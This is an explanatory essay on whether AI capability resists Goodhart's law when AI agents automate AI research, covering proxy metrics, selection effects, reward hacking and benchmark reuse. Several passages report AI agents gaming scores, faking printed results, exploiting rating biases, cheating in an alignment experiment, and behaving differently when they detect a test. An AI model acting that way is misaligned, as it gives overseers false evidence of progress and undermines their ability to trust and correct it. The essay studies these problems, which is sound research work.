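# Whether model capability resists Goodhart's law as a target for automated AI research

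## What is being optimized when an AI agent tries to improve a model?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of making other AI systems more capable. That work includes collecting data, devising algorithms and training procedures, and writing and running experiment code. Frontier AI companies already use their own best models for part of it, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

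Researchers and their agents optimize losses, benchmark scores and ratings. These are open to Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. Some researchers expect that a method which only inflates a test score will not last long, because a trained model either performs or it does not. Others answer that nobody optimizes capability itself, meaning what a trained model can do across the tasks people want done. How much the law matters here depends on which measures the agents optimize and how those measures relate to capability.

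### One cycle of automated research

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). In post-training, they turn this general predictor into something people can use by training it further on examples of good answers, people's judgements of competing answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check.

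A research agent is an AI system that proposes changes to code, data or training, runs the experiments and decides what to try next. Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is one of the simplest designs. The agent may edit only one file, which contains the model's architecture, the training loop and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). It edits the file, trains a small model for five minutes on one graphics processor and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score improved and discards it otherwise, then tries another. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. The human writes the agent's instructions but does not edit the code.

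*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes how other groups have since applied the same loop to post-training, model-serving software, and the search for adversarial attacks. Post-training research involves longer waits and more diagnosis. *Athanor* (2026) documents one turn in which an agent compared a model's answers to validation problems before training and after 25 steps of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Answers were still cutting off early. The agent rewrote the part of the trainer that generates practice answers and filtered its logic puzzles down to 6,398 smaller ones.

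Most trials produce no improvement. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), teams of agents shared a log of all earlier attempts. Across three tasks, they submitted 1,197 trials and kept 45. Another 592 ran properly but didn't improve on the best result so far, and the rest crashed, exceeded a limit or missed a required accuracy. Agents of this kind work largely by generating many candidates and using the score to select which ones to keep.

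### From validation loss to usefulness

The score in Karpathy's loop is a form of validation loss, a model's average prediction error on text that was absent from its training. The unit is bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter of English. *Byte Language Models* (2026), which measures it on 18,523 documents outside the training data, gives the formula:

bits per byte = (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) × (average loss per token ÷ ln 2)

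If a token covers 4.5 bytes on average, a loss of 3 nats per token is about 0.96 bits per byte. Lower is better. In Parameter Golf, one of the three tasks that Ning and colleagues used, 900 trials lowered the figure from 1.0810 to 1.0722. A developer cannot tell from those two numbers what the model got better at.

Here, validation loss is a proxy, a quantity that people measure and optimize in place of what they want. Estimating the value of an idea for a better training method involves several proxies.

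| Measure | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss in a short run | Prediction error of a small model after brief training | Whether better prediction brings better answers |
| Score on one benchmark | Success on one fixed set of problems | Whether the skill extends to other problems |
| Score on a suite | Success across many benchmarks | Whether the gain appears in a much larger model |
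| Performance of the full-size model | Test results for the model a company would release | Whether the tests resemble people's work |
| Usefulness to people | What people get done with the model | |

Agents usually receive a target from near the top of this table, while capability is at the bottom. Targets near the top take less time and compute to measure. An agent can repeat a five-minute run a hundred times overnight, which is impossible with a full-size pretraining run. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), whose agent works on Karpathy's code, states the goal as "Minimize the validation bits-per-byte". Toner and colleagues report that some companies track their own progress with a similar quantity, the amount of computation needed to reach a fixed training loss.

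Even the link between lower loss and higher benchmark scores holds only under certain conditions. Karpathy describes bits per byte as independent of the vocabulary size of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) cite this description as a common mistake in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. They found that bits per byte varied with the tokenizer even in untrained models; on English web text, it was lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. They then examined a network that other researchers had trained on the same documents, separately with each of 85 tokenizers. On four benchmarks, the correlation between loss and score ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, whereas a strong link between lower loss and higher scores would give a correlation near −1.

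This is partly because the loss measures how well the model predicts all of a correct answer, including its form and wording, while a multiple-choice mark depends only on which option the model scores highest.

Validation loss can still be useful to a research agent despite these results. Karpathy's loop fixes the tokenizer in a file the agent must not edit, which removes the source of variation that Schaeffer and Koyejo studied. Parameter Golf is more exposed to this variation, since Ning and colleagues assigned one of their ten specialist agents to the tokenizer.

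Some projects choose a target further down the table. In another task from Ning and colleagues, agents raised CORE, a combined score over a suite of language benchmarks, from 0.1618 to 0.2244. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the people who use the models judge each step. Their judgments are closer to usefulness, but the agents still receive them as ratings, and some agents learned to exploit a bias in the ratings related to length and formatting.

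### Goodhart's law and a worked example

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The familiar wording about measures and targets came later, from Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms that go by the name. The simplest requires only selection on an imperfect score, without any cheating or mistake.

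An invented example, purely for illustration, shows how it works. An agent tries 1,000 changes to a training script and keeps the one with the highest score. Each change has a true gain, and it also has an error, a part that moves only the score (a lucky random seed, perhaps, or a quirk of the test questions):

score = true gain + error

If the two parts are independent and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, by a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, so the winner scores about 4.6. Because the two parts vary equally, each accounts on average for half of that score, which makes the true gain about 2.3.

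Now let the error have a standard deviation of 3. The winner scores about 10.2. True gain makes up only a tenth of the variance in scores, 1 part in 1 + 9, and so its expected value is about 1.0. The noisier test has produced a winner with more than twice the score and less than half the real improvement. In both cases the best of the 1,000 changes has a true gain of about 3.24, and selection by score will usually miss it. (Real agents build each trial on earlier ones, so their candidates are not independent draws, and the figures should not be read as a forecast for any actual system.)

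*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that nothing has collapsed here, because the statistical relation between score and gain is the same after selection as before. Anyone who knew the two spreads could discount the winner's score by half, or by nine tenths, and get the right expected gain. For that reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. The argument seems right, but a researcher seldom knows the spread of the error, and discounting the winner's score doesn't recover the better changes that the agent rejected.

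The effect of selecting harder on a proxy depends on how its error is distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that when the goal and the error are both normal, and the goal varies more than the error, harder selection keeps raising the expected goal, even though the correlation between proxy and goal fades to nothing among the top scorers. They also construct a case where harder selection drives the expected goal down to its minimum. In that case, large errors tend to accompany small true gains, and the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. For errors that are independent of the goal, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* recommends optimizing freely if the error is light-tailed and holding back if it is heavy-tailed.

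Luck in a training run plausibly distorts the score only mildly. But a single edit that triggers a fault in the scoring code could raise the score more than any real improvement would, and an agent that searches through hundreds of edits may well find one.

An agent may also exploit such a fault on purpose. Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what the score's designers wanted. Manheim and Garrabrant give the human example of a teacher who changes the grades, which does nothing for learning and makes the grades useless as evidence of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left out active manipulation of the proxy on the grounds that the models in its experiments were too weak to attempt it.

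Designers of research loops now plan for agents faking their scores. Ning and colleagues keep the scoring outside the code that agents can edit, so an agent gains nothing by making its script print a better number. Karpathy's protection is weaker. His instructions forbid the agent from changing the scoring function, but the agent reads its score from the output of the training script, which is the one file it may rewrite.

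The usual check is to test the winner again. If the second test measures the same true gain with a new, independent error, the winner's expected score in the example falls from 4.6 to 2.3 in the first case and from 10.2 to 1.0 in the noisier one. A single retest in the noisier case would typically score within about 3 points of 1.0, which is enough to show that 10.2 was far too high but not that there was any gain.

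Researchers get such a test from a held-out set, which is data they keep from the agent and out of training. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) has 18 machine-learning research tasks, and the agent sees only validation scores during its 100 steps. The framework then runs the version with the best validation score once on test data the agent has never seen. This can expose a version that was selected because its validation score was lucky. It cannot catch an error that both sets of data share, and it does not show whether the task matters to anyone, because a held-out set belongs in the same row of the table as its benchmark.

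### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that capability resists Goodhart's law may mean that it is easy to measure, that it is hard to game, or that gaming it is self-correcting. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

Results are easy to measure at the top of the table, where a number arrives every five minutes, and harder to measure further down. Toner and colleagues point out that benchmarks do not reflect real-world conditions, and that current evaluations include very few "messy" tasks, those with vague specifications, a lot of context or no clear mark of success. Clean tasks are easier to write and grade, and tests of research skill rely on them too. In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave human experts and AI agents seven research problems, each with a starting solution, processors and a way to score progress. They acknowledge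 that these problems have clearer objectives and quicker feedback than real research engineering.

How hard a measure is to game depends on how far its score can move without a real improvement, and on how much of that movement an agent can cause. Convenience doesn't predict how hard a measure is to game. When a script prints its own score, the score is easy to read, but an agent could falsify it with one line of code. Human ratings cost far more to collect, yet agents in *RSI Arena* still found a way to exploit them.

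Self-correction means that later results expose a gain that exists only in the measure, and developers then drop it. An easily gamed score does limited harm if a good second test follows within the week, while a rare error in a fairly robust score can persist for years if nobody looks for it. The case for self-correction in AI research is that developers go on to build and use the models, which tests them further even if nobody planned it. This works only if the later tests don't share the original error and someone traces a disappointing result back to the method that caused it. Correction is also only partial. In the noisier version of the example, a retest reveals that the winner is worth 1.0, but it doesn't identify the change worth 3.24 among the 999 that the agent discarded.

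## Why might capability be harder to game than other research goals?

Much of the argument that capability research corrects itself comes from people who write mainly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. They worry that companies will automate capability research faster than alignment research, and they explain why by comparing the two. Capability is the easy case in that comparison, so they spend less effort defending their claims about it.

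### Clear tasks and quick feedback

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as they do about a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

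Fuzzy tasks cause little trouble when people can still recognize a good answer. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even without a definition of one. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute are concerned with fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of the results is systematically flawed.

One argument is that capabilities research contains fewer fuzzy tasks than alignment research because its targets are generally easy to measure. Developers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training process and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model will act against its developers' intentions once it is in use, and they can't safely find out by releasing a dangerous one. They rely instead on stand-ins such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal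 activity. Someone must judge how much a good result on these stand-ins reveals about how the model will behave in use, and that judgement is hard to supervise.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes mainstream AI research as demonstrating what a system can do, while alignment research has to demonstrate what nobody can make it do. It adds that mainstream research optimizes average performance, but alignment research has to bound the worst case.

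A test of 1,000 questions estimates a model's average accuracy on questions of that kind to within about 3 percentage points. But if the model does something disastrous in one conversation out of 100,000, 1,000 test conversations have only about a 1% chance of including even one case.

Lermen (2026) makes the boldest version of the claim in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, giving "the inability of a model to fake high performance" as one reason that capability is efficient to train for. Lermen contrasts this with evaluation awareness, where a model that recognizes a test of its behaviour may behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Lermen cites Anthropic's report on its Mythos model, in which probes of the model's internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29% of test transcripts, though the model mentioned it in only about 1%.

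Skill is different in this respect. A model that writes a correct proof because it has noticed that it is being tested has still written a correct proof. But Lermen's phrase fits performance better than it fits scores. A model that has memorized the answers gets a perfect score without having the skill, and evaluators cannot tell from the score alone whether a model has the skill or memorized the answers.

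The forecasting essay *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates the quality of feedback in ten research areas from 1 to 10. The five areas of capabilities research average 7.5, and the five areas of safety research average 3.4. Training and inference efficiency scores highest at 9.12, and alignment theory lowest at 1.38. Scores vary a good deal within capabilities research, where generating and curating data gets only 6. The scores are opinions that combine the author's own ratings with those of three language models. The author spent about a week on the question and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly.

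### Trying again after a mistake

The second part of the argument is that capabilities researchers can usually recover from mistakes, which matters because easy measurement would not be enough if one undetected mistake could be disastrous. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in most fields repeated attempts correct errors of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium, the luminiferous aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Psychologists have found it harder to correct errors because their hypotheses are harder to verify with confidence.

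*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between feedback that is safe and feedback that is direct. A drug developer can learn a lot by giving a new compound to patients, but the compound may kill some of them. Experiments in a petri dish are safe, but their results may not carry over to people. Developers of economically useful AI face a milder version of this trade-off. More direct tests carry greater financial and legal risks, but these may grow gradually, and even a reckless company could learn something from several failures before it had to stop.

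This also gives Griffin a way to handle fuzzy tasks. The quality of a document about company culture is hard to judge, but the company might eventually see its effect on profit. Likewise, a research idea is hard to judge in isolation, but a good one eventually leads to better benchmark results. Griffin acknowledges that such rewards may be sparse. Griffin claims only that collecting the feedback is not itself the dangerous part, and does not claim that automating capabilities research is safe, since the resulting system could be misaligned.

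Griffin wrote the note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, and Bowkis and colleagues thank Griffin for substantial contributions to their paper. The two works are best read as one line of argument, so their agreement adds little support for it.

Some people extend the argument to revenue from AI and, later, to worldwide production of chips and electricity. A developer might fool itself with benchmarks for a while, but its customers would presumably notice that the product hadn't improved. How reliably revenue tracks capability is an empirical question, and a high benchmark score can help sell a model.

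*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the difference in terms of stakes. AI agents doing capabilities research may cheat on their tasks or tell their supervisors what they want to hear. This causes bugs, delays and wasted effort, but the team can start another training run if one fails. The team may not get a second attempt if the same behaviour hides a flaw in the argument that a very powerful system is safe to release.

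There is also a recursive version of the argument, which applies when the model under improvement will do the next round of research. Lermen models this loop with a simple equation:

dC/dt = kC

In the equation dC/dt = kC, C is the AI's capability at AI research and k is a constant. The rate of improvement is proportional to current capability, so capability grows exponentially. Lermen uses the equation to argue that progress could become very fast, but acknowledges that slow experiments, finite data, limited hardware or diminishing returns could prevent this.

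The same loop should penalize false gains. A model whose score has risen without a real improvement is no better as a research agent, so it contributes less to the next round than its score predicts. Suppose a company believes each round raises its agents' research output by 10%, while the true figure is 5%. After one round, output is 1.05 times the starting level instead of 1.10, a gap that could easily be mistaken for noise. After ten rounds, it is 1.63 times instead of 2.59, a gap that would be difficult to miss.

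The company will notice the gap only if it measures research output by something other than the inflated score. If it judges its agents by how far they raise the same benchmark, a model that has become better at exploiting that benchmark will look like a better researcher, and the loop will reward the exploitation. Even a visible shortfall may have a cause other than gaming, since the bottlenecks in Lermen's list would also make progress slower than expected.

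### Five conditions for self-correction

Suppose an agent changes a training procedure in a way that raises a benchmark score without improving the model. The developer can discover this and drop the change only if five conditions hold.

1. The error shows in some later measurement. A retest that shares the original flaw will not reveal it.
2. It shows soon enough and cheaply enough. A developer can repeat a five-minute run the next morning. If the first revealing test is a full-size training run, other researchers may have spent months building on the change by then.
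3. Someone can trace the error to the change that caused it. Suppose that a disappointing model combines 20 changes. Removing each one in turn takes 20 more training runs, and removing every possible pair takes another 190.
4. Someone has a reason to act. The people best placed to find the error may be the ones who announced the gain, and a company that wins customers with a high score loses something by correcting it.
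5. The failure is survivable. The developer must still have the money to try again and must still be in control of the model.

The writers support some of these conditions much better than others. Bowkis and colleagues mainly argue that measurement is quick and takes few resources, while Carlsmith's point about failed training runs concerns survival. The appeal to revenue addresses motive, since a company that sells a useless product should eventually want to know why. None of the writers says much about tracing, which becomes harder as measurements get closer to real use. Revenue depends on price, marketing and competitors as well as on the model, so a company can learn almost nothing from a bad quarter about which change to the optimizer it should have rejected.

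Even when all five hold, they don't help if an agent wrongly discards a good method after one unlucky run. Nobody then builds anything with the method, so no later result shows the mistake.

### Alignment research can have measurable targets too

The two fields differ less sharply than the argument so far implies. Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, they mainly check whether a clear quantitative measure improved. Capabilities research includes a lot of this work. In normal science, researchers also ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether an explanation fits the data. In conceptual research, as in much of philosophy, they have little to go on except thinking and arguing.

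Carlsmith places much of alignment research in the first two groups. Researchers can measure how often a model flatters users or cheats on a task, and train it to do so less. They have full access to the model's behaviour and internals, and their experiments often need less computing power than capabilities experiments. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, and worries mainly about conceptual alignment research.

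*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), from Anthropic's research fellows programme, tested this directly. AI agents tried to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's stated belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They worked on small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, shared results and built on one another's code. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

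The agents optimized three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) ÷ (optimum − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect, has closed 0.75 of the gap. The evaluator combined these fractions across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n fractions together and takes the nth root. For results of 0.75, 0.75 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.50, but the geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore could not get a good score by improving one benchmark and ignoring the others.

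Chen and colleagues added several protections. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks they were optimizing for but never saw the test questions. A second AI system read the code for each method before training and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

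Each failure also had one hidden benchmark, and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing its data. Some hidden benchmarks differed more from the visible ones than others. The one for power seeking used unseen games from a benchmark the agents were already optimizing, while the one for hallucination used an entirely different dataset. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes, the hidden benchmark switched to a setting where the model uses tools.

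Chen and colleagues also used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine further. This made the benchmark a less independent test of the chosen methods, so they turned to Petri, which they had not used for selection. In Petri, one AI system invents scenarios, converses with the model and tries to draw out bad behaviour. They also applied the chosen methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

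According to Anthropic's summary of the project, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the visible benchmarks. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained baseline on the hidden benchmark. Tests with Petri showed improvement for almost every failure and conversation length, and the gains persisted on the larger models. Chen and colleagues caught some agents cheating, but none of the methods they reported came from a confirmed attempt to cheat.

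The comparison with people is weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. On deception, the human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents closed 85%. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that using the best attempt biases the figure upwards.

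When agents optimized only one benchmark, the result did not generalize. The successful runs relied on several different measures of the same failure, which suggests that the breadth of the target did much to keep the agents from gaming it.

The methods in this experiment were also supposed to preserve capability, but scores for following instructions fell for the reported method on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These methods passed the capability check because, with 200 test prompts, it could reliably detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Each drop might be noise on its own, but a drop in all ten cases probably is not. A capability may therefore decline unnoticed when an agent is optimizing something else, even if a program can score that capability automatically.

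In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Both scores came from Petri, which was an independent check in the main experiment, but here the agent was optimizing for it. The 65% is therefore less persuasive than a similar result on an unseen test would be.

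The study largely undermines any claim that only capabilities researchers can use automatic scores and hidden tests. The ten failures meet the first two conditions for self-correction fairly well, because someone had already built good benchmarks for them. Chen and colleagues say that agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability if its harder failures appear only after days of agentic work. The remaining difference is mostly in the final test, because a company can release a mediocre model and learn from the complaints, but it can't learn from a catastrophe in the same way.

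### Judgements that no metric settles

Capabilities research also has fuzzy tasks. Carlsmith, who notes that he is not a capabilities researcher, thinks the work takes creativity, interpretation of data and taste in choosing experiments. An agent that raises a fixed score needs only some of these skills, because a person has already decided what to measure and what counts as success.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without giving them a score to raise. An agent worked on the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had no access to the paper, and because the findings were not yet public, it could not look them up or remember them from training. Each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's manuscript as they would a conference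 submission.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data fall outside what a tabular-data model can handle. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in credit for model calls, additional GPU credit, and web access.

The agents did all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite, but did not help with the research itself. The original authors were impressed by much of this, and noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

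The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had tested reasonable hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. On the personas question, the agent had planned about 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed there, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

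The agents received feedback from an AI reviewer, which never recommended accepting their drafts and raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. An agent can see from a lower validation loss that its last edit helped, but after a rejection with a long list of faults, it has to work out which fault is fatal and whether to start again. Kirgis and colleagues also could not establish whether the AI reviewer could tell good papers from bad ones, since both papers were bad and it might have rejected anything.

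No significant reward hacking was found in the agents' logs. The agents tended to abandon their more marketable claims and report negative results. They failed because of poor judgement, and even a perfectly honest agent would have failed in the same way.

The experiment covered only two papers, which cannot represent the field. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the manuscripts, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, so a fault specific to one model or its software is a less likely explanation. The findings may not hold for newer models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

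Neither project set out to make a model more capable in general. The study is good evidence that AI research includes judgements without a metric, but weaker evidence about how often capabilities researchers depend on them. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development needs open-ended research and how much proceeds by improving well-specified scores. If most of it proceeds by improving scores, agents could make rapid progress despite poor taste.

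Griffin would answer that bad judgement eventually shows up as a lack of progress on benchmarks. That seems right for a whole research programme, but it may take a long time, and it helps little with any single decision. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours. A company whose agents did this routinely would progress more slowly than it might have, with no failed product or suspicious score to alert it.

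### Does Goodhart's law apply to capabilities too?

The most direct objection is that developers of capable AI must also train their models on proxies. If a proxy rewards code that passes its tests or papers that impress a reader, optimization may produce code that breaks in use and papers with false results. Carlsmith observes that models already exploit their rewards on the kind of coding tasks capabilities research depends on. On this view, difficulty specifying what we want could hold back capability as well as alignment.

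One reply is to withhold the reward until the outcome is clear. For example, an owner could give an AI $100,000, tell it to make money, and reward it only after withdrawing $1 billion and spending a year checking for fraud, so a plausible business plan wouldn't be enough. The same approach could work for software or inventions, because people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. This works only if the AI can't seize the reward or deceive the owner for longer than the year of checks.

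In principle, capability may resist Goodhart's law better than some other research goals, because at least some kinds of capability have an outcome that people care about and can eventually observe. It is difficult to see what the equivalent would be for the alignment of a system powerful enough to prevent its own correction. But an agent cannot use a reward that arrives after several years to choose among a hundred experiments tonight. It needs an earlier signal, which will be a proxy. The eventual outcome can reveal that a proxy has gone badly wrong, though the agent still makes most of its choices using the proxy.

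This problem may grow as models improve. A commenter on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* notes that developers can now learn a lot from tasks that take an AI minutes or hours. Once models succeed at most tasks that take a week, the obvious way to compare two models is to give them harder tasks and wait for the results. Developers can try to speed up those evaluations, or they can find an easily measured proxy for capability and use it to guide their progress. The commenter makes an exception for research on training and inference efficiency, which has the highest feedback rating in the essay.

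## Did years of reusing the same tests mislead machine-learning research?

Human researchers optimized proxies long before AI agents did. For about a decade, people who built image classifiers tuned them against the same few test sets, published whatever scored higher and based their next project on it. If optimizing a benchmark score soon made the score worthless, that should have happened with these tests. Their record is the best historical evidence that gains in machine learning are mostly real, and researchers have since studied the same question with AI agents.

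### How a score leaks information about a test

A held-out set is a fair test only while nothing about its examples has influenced the model. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping such data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Each score a researcher acts on reveals a little about the particular examples in the set, and later models may come to depend on that information.

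The risk depends on how researchers choose which models to test. Let n be the number of test examples and k the number of models. If researchers choose all k models without looking at the test, the models' scores will differ from their true accuracies by at most about √(log k / n). If they choose each model based on earlier scores, the error can reach about √(k / n), according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). This second error doubles whenever k quadruples, while the first grows much more slowly.

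*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how to reach the larger error without any skill. An attacker repeatedly submits random answers to a test of yes-or-no questions. About half of the submissions score slightly above 50% by luck. The attacker keeps those and answers each question by a majority vote among them, which combines their small advantages into a larger one. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random submissions, the luckiest single submission would score about 52.6%, but the vote would score about 61%. Both would score about 50% on new questions.

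Nobody does research this way, but ordinary steps can have a similar effect. An analyst might use held-out data to find the variables that correlate with an outcome, then use the same data to check a model built from those variables. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an experiment in which this was enough to cause overfitting, where a score reflects the particular test examples more than the population they came from.

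Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, requires competition organizers to publish a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise to repeat that previous best. Lucky improvements soon become rare, so the voting attack gains very little. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow this rule without knowing it, if they use the test only to check whether a new model scores well above the best so far.

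### New test sets for old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked for overfitting on two heavily used benchmarks. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet has photographs in 1,000. The team built new test sets from the original image sources, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. They then ran a decade's worth of published models on the new test sets.

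Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. Random sampling could explain only about one point of each drop.

Later models lost the least accuracy, even though they came from more rounds of tuning against the old images. If years of tuning had caused the loss, these models should have lost the most.

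| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (a method that preceded deep networks) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

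Plotted against the old scores, the new scores lie close to a straight line on both benchmarks. Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and each point on ImageNet to about 1.1. The models' ranking hardly changed, although it was less reliable for models with nearly equal scores. For example, the models in first and fourth place on the old ImageNet test, at 82.9% and 82.5%, both scored 72.2% on the new one.

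Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply harder, and they showed how easily the selection method can change a test's difficulty. They asked at least ten paid workers whether each candidate photograph belonged to its category. On a test set built from the photographs that workers chose most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. On a set that matched the original's rate of agreement among workers, it was 11.8 points lower, although the labels were correct in both sets.

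The experiment could not rule out a kind of overfitting in which reuse inflates all the scores by the same amount, because that would not change the ranking or the slope. Testing for it requires fresh examples from exactly the same source as the old ones.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, divides each competition's test set, usually at random, into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the contest, but their private scores, which decide the winner, stay secret until the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

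Public and private scores agreed closely in most of the competitions. Even among the top submissions, apparent overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy. Of the competitions scored by accuracy, the one with the most submissions (35,247) showed little sign of overfitting.

Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had unusually large gaps. One had not divided its data at random. Of the other four, one had a public test of only 90 examples, two had private tests of 209 and 100 examples, and one used brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test examples. They also found more gaps than chance alone would predict, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred, but too little to change the conclusions.

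Several things could explain why reuse did so little damage. Besides the habit that Blum and Hardt describe, researchers tend to submit similar models that make many of the same mistakes, which leaves less room to exploit a test. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the worst possible damage is smaller when each question has many possible answers, as in ImageNet. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to choose between the explanations they considered.

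Agents may not share the habits that protected people, and they are much faster. A hundred agents working at the pace of Karpathy's overnight loop would need four nights to match the busiest Kaggle competition's 35,000 submissions. Automated searches can overfit too. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), an analysis of software that tunes training settings, found some overfitting in about 40% of runs.

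### Methods that fit into 32 tokens

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested another explanation on AI agents. A researcher may use a test hundreds of times, but the resulting method is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a network design, an optimizer and a batch size. A list that short can hold little information about the peculiarities of thousands of test examples.

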